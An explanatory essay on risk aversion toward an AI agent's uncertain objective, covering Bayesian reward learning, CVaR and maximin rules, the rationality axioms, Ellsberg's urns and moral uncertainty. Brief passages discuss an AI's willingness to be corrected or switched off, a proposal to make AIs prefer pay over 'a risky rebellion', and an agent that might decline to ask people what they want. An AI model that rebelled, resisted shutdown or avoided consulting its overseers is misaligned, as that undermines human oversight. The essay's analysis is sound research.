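# Should an agent be risk-averse about uncertainty over its own objective?

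## Uncertainty about the objective, and what risk aversion toward it means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that score well under its objective, or reward function. Designers have usually written this function by hand, and the agent has taken it as given. But people are bad at writing down what they want, so much research now has the agent infer the reward function from what people choose, do or write. The evidence seldom identifies a single reward function, so the agent has several candidates, each with a probability, and must act even though they score outcomes differently.

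Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, ask how an agent should act when it does not know which objective is the true one. It can score each plan under every candidate objective, weight the scores by the candidates' probabilities, and choose the plan with the highest weighted average, or expected reward. Or it can be risk-averse, which here means valuing a plan at less than its expected reward when its score differs between candidates. Researchers have offered at least five reasons for risk aversion, and there is one serious objection to it.

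### Where the probabilities come from

The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which candidate reward function is the true one. It starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate before any evidence comes in. For each candidate, it works out the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were the true reward function. It multiplies this likelihood by the prior and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Methods differ mainly in the evidence they use and the likelihood they assume for it.

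Much of the evidence comes from comparisons, in which a person sees two pieces of behavior, A and B, and picks the one that seems better. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the person picks A with probability exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))), where R is the true reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied this formula to ranked recordings of Atari games. Computing the likelihood requires only each recording's total reward under a candidate reward function, without solving a planning problem, so they could draw 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores R(A) and R(B), so adding a constant to every score doesn't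 change the probabilities. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats a learned reward model as a computable proxy for the true reward and warns against reading its raw scores as absolute values.

Demonstrations work in a similar way. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert's probability of taking an action grows exponentially with the long-run reward it brings under the true reward function. Demonstrations can still leave the reward function uncertain. In their four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behavior equally well. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the circumstances the designer had in mind, which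 leaves the agent unsure about circumstances the designer never thought of.

Having computed a posterior, most methods then make little use of its spread. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer how a user weighs between 16 and 29 different qualities of a text or caption from that user's pairwise choices. They then build the personalized model from the posterior mean of the weights, and the spread serves to report how much the choices left open. A reward model for language models in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) likewise returns two numbers for each answer, a utility score and a confidence score. An agent that wants to be risk-averse needs the second kind of number. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, make this complaint about existing ways of inferring preferences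 from choices: they typically produce a single best estimate, and no risk-averse rule can run on that. (The distribution they learn describes how preferences vary across people and contexts, which is a different thing from ignorance about one fixed objective, but the technical need is the same.)

### A robot at the edge of new terrain

To illustrate the rules, suppose a robot has to cross open country. It learned its objective from people who only ever walked the known path, and it can now take a shortcut over new terrain where birds nest. It can predict what will happen if it takes the shortcut, but it does not know how much people mind. It gives probability 0.9 to hypothesis H1, under which they do not mind at all and the shortcut is a clear gain, and probability 0.1 to H2, under which they mind a great deal. The robot can also stay where it is, or it can ask first, which lowers its utility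 by 1, and then take whichever route the answer favors.

| Plan | Score under H1 (probability 0.9) | Score under H2 (probability 0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New terrain | 10 | −30 | 6 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |

More comparisons between walks along the known path will not change the robot's probabilities of 0.9 for H1 and 0.1 for H2, because the two hypotheses agree about such walks and make each comparison equally likely. The robot is unsure because it lacks comparisons that involve the new terrain, and a single one could change the probabilities substantially. Suppose β is 0.5 and somebody prefers a recording of the known path to a recording of the shortcut. That choice had about a 5 percent chance under H1 and was close to certain under H2, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of H1 from 0.9 to about 0.3.

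### Why the spread drops out, and when it comes back

Take away the asking option for a moment. An agent that maximizes expected reward now behaves exactly as if it were certain of its objective, with the posterior mean in the place of the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir gave a short proof. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits that a plan makes to state s, with later visits discounted if the agent discounts the future. Then:

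- The plan's value under a reward function R is the sum over states of d(s) × R(s).
- The visits depend on the plan and on how the world works, and they are the same whichever R is true.
- Averaging over the posterior therefore gives the sum of d(s) × E[R(s)], where E[R(s)] is the posterior mean reward at s.
- That is the plan's value under the mean reward function, so the best plan for the mean is the best plan in expectation.

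In the example, the robot would still cross if it replaced its two hypotheses with a single one under which the new terrain scores 6. It would also cross if the two scores were 7 and −3, or 110 and −930, because both pairs also have a mean of 6. The chance of a disaster lowers the mean but has no other effect on the decision. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues note in their appendix that an agent planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had worked to give it.

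The second step of the proof fails when the agent can learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the result about ignoring reward uncertainty assumes an agent that cannot find out more about its reward function. A robot that asks first visits the new terrain only if H1 is true, so its visits vary with R and can't be factored out of the average. If asking were free, the robot would get 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, or 9.4 in expectation, against 6 for crossing without asking. The answer is therefore worth 3.4, and the robot should be willing to give up as much as 3.4 in reward to get it. If it had replaced its beliefs with their mean beforehand, it would have valued asking at 6 − 1 = 5 and walked onto the nesting ground without asking.

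The robot that asks is still maximizing expected reward, and it is careful only because care increases that expected reward, so none of this is risk aversion. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain that this sort of agent generally has to balance the reward it can get now, what it can learn about the objective, and its ability to pursue the true objective later. For example, a household robot should be able to bake a cake before it knows how its owners want the walls painted, but it should not destroy the option of painting them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives an exact version of this trade-off for an agent that has a fixed probability of learning the true reward function at each step. Until the agent learns it, the best policy trades average reward against the average ability to achieve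 the various candidate objectives later, and that probability sets the balance.

How much asking first helps the agent depends on the quality of the answers. The strategy assumes a person who always replies and is always right. In a similar example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent initially assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one for a career as a banker and one for a career as a doctor. It loses 0.1 reward for each step it takes to reach a parent, who will tell it which is correct. The agent can choose which parent to ask, and either parent may give either answer, so it has some influence over what it will learn.

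### Rules that give bad cases more weight

Risk-averse rules depart from maximizing expected reward even when the agent cannot learn anything more. Four such rules are common. The simplest is the worst-case rule, or maximin, which gives each plan its lowest score across a set of candidate reward functions and chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. Without the asking option, the lowest scores are 4 for the known path, −30 for the new terrain and 0 for staying still, so the robot takes the known path. It would do the same if H2 had a probability of one in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities once the set is fixed.

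The decision then depends on which candidates are in the set. One option is to keep just enough of them to hold the truth with some chosen probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that applying the worst-case rule to the best-chosen set of this kind is the same as maximizing *value at risk*, the score that a plan reaches or exceeds with the chosen probability. In the example, if the set must hold the truth with probability 0.9, it can contain H1 alone. The new terrain's worst score is then 10, so the robot crosses. This is alarming because the rule ignores the possible score of −30, which falls in the discarded tenth of the posterior.

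For this reason, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of value at risk. CVaR at level α is the average score over the worst fraction α of the posterior. (Their level is 1 − α, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expectation, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the new terrain, the worst tenth of the posterior is H2, so CVaR is −30 for any α up to 0.1. Above that, the average includes some of H1 and CVaR is 10 − 4/α, which gives −10 at α = 0.2, 2 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 0.8. The known path has a CVaR of 4 at every level. The two plans tie at α = 2/3, so the robot crosses the new terrain only if it averages over more than the worst two thirds of its posterior.

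Brown, Niekum and Petrik then mix CVaR with the expectation, with a weight the user sets. With CVaR at level 0.1, the robot would take the shortcut only if the user put more than 94 percent of the weight on the expectation.

The *variance penalty* is older and comes from finance. It scores a plan at its expected reward minus a constant times the variance of its reward across the candidates. Its known defect is that it penalizes rewards above the expected value as heavily as rewards below it. A plan that scored 4 under H1 and 44 under H2 would have a variance of 144, the same as the new terrain. That plan is at least as good as the known path under either hypothesis, yet an agent with a penalty constant above 1/36 would choose the known path.

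The *entropic rule* avoids this. It scores a plan at −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)], where X is the plan's reward under a candidate drawn from the posterior and θ is a positive number. The exponential gives low rewards more weight than their probability alone would. When θ is near 0, the score is approximately the expected reward minus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, the score approaches the worst case among the candidates with nonzero probability. If one plan does at least as well as another under every candidate, its entropic score is never lower.

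Each of the four rules needs a setting (a set, a level or a strength) that its definition doesn't fix. Apart from the expectation inside them, the rules also depend on where each candidate objective's zero lies. In the example, giving staying still a score of 0 under both hypotheses is a choice.

### Three things called risk aversion

Writers use "risk-averse" for at least three different attitudes, and an argument for one of them is easily taken for an argument for another.

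One is aversion to chance in outcomes. Suppose the robot can also cross an old bridge. Under both hypotheses, the bridge holds with probability 0.9, for a score of 10, and gives way with probability 0.1, for a score of −30. These are the same odds and scores as for the new terrain, but both candidate reward functions give the bridge an expected score of 6. A robot that applies CVaR across its candidates will therefore rate the bridge at 6 for every α and cross it, though it refuses the new terrain at any α below 2/3. A robot that is averse to chance in outcomes will refuse both if its aversion is strong enough.

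People do show this first kind of risk aversion, and it affects how an agent should interpret their preferences. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. In preliminary experiments, they compared a learner that assumed people judge gambles by expected utility with one that assumed people overweight rare bad events and feel losses more than gains. The second learner recovered considerably better reward functions when the preferences came from risk-sensitive users. This is a reason to model people's attitudes to risk correctly, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do about its remaining uncertainty over the reward function. Brown, Niekum and Petrik see no obvious way to adapt methods that copy a demonstrator's attitude to risk so that they hedge across reward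 functions.

Another attitude is diminishing returns in money or other resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research group, recommends training AI systems to prefer $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The suggested utility of wealth w is 1 − exp(−αw), where α is a coefficient of risk aversion, unrelated to the level in CVaR. With a coefficient of 0.01, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. Such a system still maximizes expected utility, and it may be entirely certain of its objective. Forethought's example is a system whose objective is paperclips, and the training is meant to make it prefer modest, reliable pay to a risky rebellion.

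That formula resembles the entropic rule because both use an exponential transformation, and the resemblance causes some of the confusion. Forethought's formula transforms dollars, whereas the entropic rule transforms reward, which should already reflect any diminishing returns in dollars. Only the third attitude, aversion to disagreement among candidate reward functions, is risk aversion toward objective uncertainty.

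### Five reasons and an objection

The case for this third attitude draws on several separate worries. The posterior may be wrong. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues observe, when two sources of evidence about a person's wishes conflict, at least one of the methods behind them is confidently mistaken. Even a sensible average over candidate objectives is a proxy, and optimizing a proxy hard tends to select plans whose true reward it overstates, a loss called the Goodhart effect. Many people also prefer known odds to unknown ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion, and the odds over what people really want are about as hard to know as any. A wrong objective can do far more harm when a car meets a strange object in the road than when a robot vacuum meets a strange pattern on the floor. Finally, an agent that takes seriously the chance that its objective is wrong may be readier to let people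 correct it or switch it off.

One objection to this caution is that it leads to inaction, because for almost any useful plan, somebody can find a candidate reward function that scores it terribly. A car that rejected every such plan would never merge onto a busy highway.

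## What the axioms of rational choice permit

The classic argument for maximizing expected reward starts from a few conditions on how an agent ranks *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. The conditions, known as axioms, go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists four:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
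- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and it prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A or C to a gamble on B or C at the same odds, whatever C is.

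An agent whose ranking satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Its choices determine these numbers except for their zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

### From one objective to several

In 1955, John Harsanyi used these axioms to prove a theorem about societies. Suppose each member's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms, and so does society's. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, and prefers one if it is better for some members and worse for none (the *Pareto condition*). Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

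To apply the theorem to an uncertain objective, put the candidate reward functions in the place of the members and the agent's overall ranking in the place of society's. With two candidates, H1 and H2, the proof is short:

- Each plan has an expected score under H1 and another under H2, so it corresponds to a point on a plane.
- By the Pareto condition, plans at the same point are equally good overall, so overall utility depends only on the point.
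- A coin flip between two plans lies halfway between their points. Because the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, its overall utility is also halfway between theirs, and the same goes for other odds.
- Only a linear function behaves this way, so overall utility is w1 × (score under H1) + w2 × (score under H2), plus a constant. The Pareto condition makes both weights positive.

This proof does not require the weights to equal the agent's probabilities for H1 and H2. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, goes further for an agent who is unsure which axiology, or theory of what is good, is true. The overall ranking there also covers lotteries that give the theories different probabilities. If that ranking and every theory satisfy the axioms and the Pareto condition, the better option is the one with the greater expected moral value. This requires the agent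 to rank some strange options, such as a button that helps an animal if one theory is true and a person if another is. Such options are at least conceivable, and a ranking that left them out would be incomplete.

### The axiom that a cautious agent gives up

The worst-case rule, CVaR and the entropic rule are not weighted sums, so each must break one of the conditions. A small example shows which one. Two hypotheses are equally likely. Plan A is right under one and plan B is right under the other. Plan A+ is a slight improvement on A.

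| Option | Score under H1 | Score under H2 | Worst case | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A+ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Coin flip between A+ and A | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The worst-case rule ranks the coin flip between A and B above both A and B. It also ranks A+ above B, so under independence it should rank a coin flip between A+ and A above a coin flip between B and A. But it scores the first at 0.05 and the second at 0.5. The milder rules depart from independence in the same direction. CVaR at level 0.8 scores A at 0.375 and the entropic rule with θ = 1 scores it at 0.38, while both score the coin flip between A and B at 0.5.

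The coin flip does guarantee an even chance of doing the right thing whichever hypothesis is true. Peter Diamond used a similar example against Harsanyi in 1967: if only one of two people can have some good, society may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. But the coin toss is appealing there because it is fair to two people who each have a claim to the good. Candidate reward functions have no such claims, since at most one of them is true and nothing is lost by ignoring the others.

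The worst-case rule also violates continuity, because under it the robot from the previous section takes the shortcut only if H1 is certain. CVaR and the entropic rule satisfy continuity.

An agent could satisfy independence and still be cautious by penalizing low final scores, whatever caused them. Suppose the robot applies the entropic formula with θ = 0.1 to every final score. It rates the old bridge, which holds with probability 0.9 under both hypotheses, at about −8.5, and takes the known path, worth 4. But the bridge has an expected score of 6 under both hypotheses, so the robot violates the Pareto condition. It would refuse the bridge even if it were certain of H1, and so act against the only objective it believed in. That seems much harder to defend than violating independence.

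### Does risk aversion count the same danger twice?

Utilities already include an attitude to risk. Suppose a person's utility for winning x dollars is √x. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for sure, so the person would sell the gamble for $25 even though its average prize is $50. Now suppose an agent acting for this person is also cautious about utilities, and averages their square roots. It would value the gamble at $6.25 and might sell it for $7. The person would call that a mistake, because the agent has counted the same dislike of risk twice.

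The objection applies to the robot if its scores are true utilities. Under H2, staying still is worth 0, the known path 4 and the nesting ground −30. People with these utilities would accept a gamble between the known path and the nesting ground, rather than stay still, only if the chance of the nesting ground were below about 12 percent. The −30 already includes all their horror of trampled nests, so a robot that marks the shortcut down further substitutes its own attitude for theirs.

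This objection to extra caution about outcomes is convincing, but it is less clear that it applies to caution about objectives. The utilities under H1 reflect what people would think of a shaky bridge if H1 were true, but not any attitude to the possibility that H1 is false. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) distinguishes empirical risk, which concerns the facts, from normative risk, which concerns the correct standard of value. In the paper's example, a public health institution may know everything about the effects of compulsory vaccination and still be unsure how to weigh people's well-being against their freedom.

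Under expected value theory, an agent takes its attitude to empirical risk from the candidate valuations but is always neutral toward normative risk. So it can be certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse and still be indifferent to risk when it is unsure which valuation that is. Dietrich and Jabarian find this arbitrary, and give a conditional defence of an "impartial" theory, under which the agent takes its attitude to both kinds of risk from the candidates. It should then be risk-averse about which candidate is correct if all of them are risk-averse, but not if none is. On this view, the agent learns how cautious to be from people, along with everything else, which leaves little room for a designer to add a margin of safety. The published version, *Decision under normative uncertainty* (2021), shows that even "maximize expected value" has several readings, which can lead to different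 decisions depending on whether the agent averages over facts or over valuations first.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord take the more usual position that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts, and so should maximize expected "choiceworthiness" when they can compare it across moral theories. Their argument rests on this analogy, so it would equally support risk aversion about moral uncertainty if risk aversion turned out to be right for uncertainty about facts.

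### Learned rewards are not always utilities

The double-counting objection depends on the scores being utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which are derived from choices between lotteries. Learned reward functions mostly come from choices between two sure things, such as two recordings or two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap R(A) − R(B) measures how reliably people pick A over B rather than how much they care. Almost everybody would pick $11 over $10, and keeping their house over losing it. The model could give both choices a similar gap, though nobody would take similar risks to gain a dollar and to save their house.

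The problem is worse for disasters. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, people pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons. A few hundred comparisons can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 30 or 300, so the prior mostly determines the size of the penalty. The axioms don't privilege the average of such numbers.

So the reply is correct, but it supports converting the rewards into utilities, not adopting a risk-averse rule. The conversion takes evidence about how people choose between gambles, and Tung, Wu and colleagues collected such evidence for robots moving among people. It could make the agent bolder or more careful. It also happens inside each candidate reward function, so it lowers the score of a bridge that may collapse as much as the score of ground where people may mind about the birds. It therefore gives the agent no reason to treat the two differently.

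If nobody has collected choices between gambles, the agent's uncertainty about its objective includes the conversion. Suppose the robot thinks the shortcut's score under H2 is equally likely to be −30 or −300. The mean is then −165 and the shortcut's overall expected score is −7.5, so a robot that maximizes expected reward keeps to the known path even without risk aversion.

### Ellsberg's urns

Other decision theorists start from choices that many people make even though the axioms forbid them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe the best-known case, which Daniel Ellsberg invented. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

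| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Yellow pays the same whichever bet they choose in each pair, so by independence it shouldn't affect their choice. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that these choices are not mistakes, because many reasonable people don't wish to follow the axioms here and their choices follow a simple rule. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, since the two preferred bets are the ones with known odds.

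In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* to describe such people. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set includes every possible mixture of black and yellow, the bets in the table are worth $33, $0, $33 and $67 to the agent, who therefore makes the typical choices. This is the worst-case rule applied to probability distributions instead of reward functions.

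Maxmin expected utility has a drawback for anybody who wants to choose a degree of caution. Suppose one agent considers anything from 20 to 40 black balls and another anything from 0 to 60. The second may know less about the urn, or it may know just as much and be more cautious, and the set doesn't show which. To separate belief from attitude, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take two averages. For each distribution π, the agent works out the expected utility of a bet. It then applies an increasing function φ to that number and averages the results, using its own probabilities μ for the various distributions:

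V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [ u(f) ] ) ]

Here f is the bet and u is the ordinary utility function. The probabilities μ represent the agent's beliefs, and the curvature of φ represents its attitude to not knowing the odds. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose that the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, that utility equals dollars, and that φ is the square root. The red bet is worth √33.3, or 5.8. The black bet is worth the average of √66.7 and √0, or 4.1. Red or yellow is worth 7.9, and black or yellow is worth 8.2. This agent therefore also makes the typical choices, even though it gives red and black the same probability, 1/3.

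Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion corresponds to φ(x) = −(1/α) × exp(−αx), where α is the strength of the aversion. If reward functions replace the distributions, this φ gives the same ranking as the entropic rule, which is separately justified as protection against a wrong posterior. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maxmin expected utility over the distributions the agent thinks possible.

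### From unknown odds to unknown objectives

The same mathematics is easy to apply to uncertainty about reward functions. A candidate reward function gives each plan an expected score, just as a possible mixture of balls gives each bet an expected payoff. The robot's two risky routes also resemble Ellsberg's bets. The bridge and the new terrain offer the same scores at the same odds, but the robot knows the bridge's odds as a fact about bridges, while its odds for the new terrain are a guess about people.

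Klibanoff and colleagues motivate ambiguity aversion with the example of a manager who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain expert is the best informed. The manager may consider this probability much less well founded than a 20 percent chance in a lottery, and so want to be more cautious when relying on it. The robot's probability of 0.1 is poorly founded in the same way, because it came largely from the prior.

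Dietrich and Jabarian object to treating uncertainty about value as uncertainty about facts. In the standard theory, a state of the world settles the facts, and a separate utility function specifies how good each outcome is. If the state also includes the correct valuation, it determines how good every outcome is, and the standard theory no longer applies in its original form. They add that observation can remove uncertainty about facts but not about value. This difference matters less for an agent whose objective is to do what certain people want, because what they want is largely a fact about them that the agent can ask about.

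How much the agent can learn depends on its evidence. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give new axioms for the smooth model and study the special case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. A robot that can request any comparison is in a similar position, so its ambiguity may be temporary. But no amount of data would put a robot in that position if it only sees people on the known path.

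Ellsberg's cases show at most that it is permissible for an agent to be averse to uncertainty about its objective, not that it ought to be. People who avoid the black bet are deciding for themselves, whereas an agent that avoids the new terrain is deciding for people who may not share its attitude. Every bet on the urn also pays in dollars, so a person can compare what they would win under different mixtures of balls, but there may be no common unit for comparing outcomes under rival objectives.

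### Cautious expected utility

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) presents an economic model of an agent that is unsure of its utility function. The agent has a set of utility functions for money. For each one, it calculates a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that would be exactly as good as the lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. For example, if its certainty equivalents for an even chance of $10,000 or nothing range from $3,500 to $4,500, it will pay at most $3,500 for that lottery.

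The model explains a well-known violation of independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and 80 percent took the sure $3,000. They also offered a choice between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000, which divides both original chances by four. Independence requires the same choice in both cases, but more than half chose the $3,000 option in the first and the $4,000 option in the second. An agent with just two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x to the power 0.8, makes the same choices. It values the 80 percent chance of $4,000 at $2,904, less than the sure $3,000. In the second case, it values the chance of $4,000 at $535 and the chance of $3,000 at $530.

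This agent gives up only part of independence. Its preferences are still complete, transitive and continuous, and it prefers more money to less. In place of independence it satisfies *negative certainty independence*: if it likes a lottery at least as much as a sure sum, it still does when both are mixed with a third lottery at the same odds. A sure sum can therefore have a special appeal that it loses in a mixture, but a risky lottery can't. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies these conditions exactly when it behaves as if it valued each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent across some set of utility functions. A worst-case rule over objectives can therefore have its own axiomatic basis, at least when the objectives disagree only about how to value gambles for money.

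*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the model to other goods. Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. When they are buying, the bad case is that it is worth $1, so they will pay at most $1. When they are selling, the bad case is that it is worth $2, so they will accept no less than $2. At a price of $1.50, they neither buy nor sell.

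People do behave like this, and demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point to experiments in which this gap did not correlate with people's dislike of losing bets, and to reviews in which it shrinks as goods become more familiar. Uncertainty about value fits these findings better. They are some evidence that people are cautious when they don't know what they want, and they show that this caution favors leaving things as they are.

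### Rival scales and a common unit

An agent can avoid comparing utilities directly by converting the value each candidate objective assigns to an option into an amount of money. This works only if more money is better under every candidate objective, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that the choice of unit can affect the result. An agent whose objectives don't meet this condition needs another way to put them on one scale.

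The difficulty is that a utility function's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every score under H2 by 10 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but the shortcut's expected score falls from 6 to −21 and the known path's rises from 4 to 7.6, so the robot switches to the known path. The worst-case rule also depends on where each function's zero is set. Adding 40 to every score under H2 again leaves people's preferences unchanged, but the known path then scores 4 and 44, and the shortcut 10 and 10. The robot now takes the shortcut under the worst-case rule, while the ranking under expected value stays the same because every plan gains 4 points.

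Riedener answers the question of units by defining two differences in value, under two different theories, as equal if they count equally in the overall ranking. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore can't be risk-averse about value, because anything that looks like caution is a larger unit for one of the theories. For example, a robot that refuses the shortcut may count a point under H2 more than 1.6 times as much as a point under H1. The definition is coherent, but it doesn't much help a designer, who needs to know the units before the robot can have an overall ranking. Larger units also can't reproduce everything a cautious agent does, because no choice of units makes a coin flip better than both A and B.

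When theories offer no basis for comparison, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling them so that each has the same variance across the options. This gives the theories equal influence, but it also removes differences in how much is at stake under each. Suppose the robot can take the known path, take the shortcut or stay still. On the original scores, it should avoid the shortcut once the probability of H2 exceeds 15 percent. Equalizing the variances raises that threshold to 39 percent because it reduces the weight of the disaster.

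For objectives learned from people, a better option is to fix the scale with outcomes that the candidate objectives agree about. In the robot's table, staying still scores 0 and the known path scores 4 under both hypotheses, which sets a zero and a unit for each. This still assumes that the known path is worth the same under both. People who care a lot about nesting birds might care less than others about getting across the country, in which case 4 points would be too many for the known path under H2.

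### Trades, second thoughts and free information

The most common defence of the axioms is that an agent which breaks them can lose for certain. Suppose the worst-case agent can give up 0.1 for a coin flip between A and B. It accepts, because the flip has an expected score of 0.4 under both hypotheses, while choosing A or B outright has a lowest score of 0. If the coin lands on A and the agent applies its rule afresh, A's lowest score is again 0, so it gives up another 0.1 to flip again. Each flip leaves it worse off under both hypotheses, and it never settles on a plan.

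According to Bales, arguments of this kind exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. The worst-case rule leads to this behavior, which is odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms just to avoid exploitation. To exploit an inconsistent system, someone has to know about the inconsistency, be in a position to use it and find this easier than ordinary fraud or threats. Perfect consistency also takes computation and effort that developers could put into other abilities. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Bales is only predicting how AI systems will behave, but the same considerations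 are reasons not to treat exploitability as a decisive objection to a cautious design.

A simpler remedy for the repeated coin flips is for the agent to choose a plan for the whole sequence at the start, such as "flip once and accept the result", and carry it out. A human may find that hard, but methods for machines often work this way already. Brown, Niekum and Petrik, for example, compute an entire policy before the agent acts. The agent must then be willing to keep to the plan even if its rule, applied afresh halfway through, would reject it. Another partial remedy applies to maxmin expected utility. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent using this rule stays consistent if its set of probabilities has a particular structure and the order in which it receives information is fixed in advance.

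Another objection concerns information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximizes expected utility never does worse in expectation by making a free observation before it decides. Ahmed and Salow explain why in *Don't Look Now*. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each finding, whereas one that decides first must pick a single act for all of them. Looking first can't have a lower expected utility, because the agent could still pick the same act whatever it finds. Suppose you can bet $1 at even odds on a horse with a 50 percent chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster will predict a win with probability 0.4. The horse's chance of winning is 0.8 if he does and 0.3 if he doesn't. If you listen, and bet only when he predicts a win, you make 24 cents on average.

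Without independence, free information can be unwelcome. A version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows how. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four bets pay as follows:

| Number drawn | Bet a1 | Bet a2 | Bet a3 | Bet a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |
| 2 to 11 | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 12 to 100 | nothing | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

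Most people prefer a1 to a2 but a4 to a3. Suppose they could first find out, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, a1 and a3 are the same bet, and so are a2 and a4, so they must rank both pairs the same way. In one of the two choices, they will then be willing to take a bet they now reject. If that choice is between a3 and a4, they might pay a dollar not to find out. In the same way, an agent averse to uncertainty about its objective may decline to ask people what they want.

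Ahmed and Salow set out several replies without endorsing them. One is that no bookmaker who knows your preferences is waiting to charge you to stay ignorant. Another is that the money isn't clearly wasted, because you knew that you would not choose a4 after learning that the number was low, so you could never really have had a4 for free. A third is that free information isn't obviously good for everybody, because it can be misleading, and a risk-averse person may reasonably give that possibility more weight than expected utility theory does.

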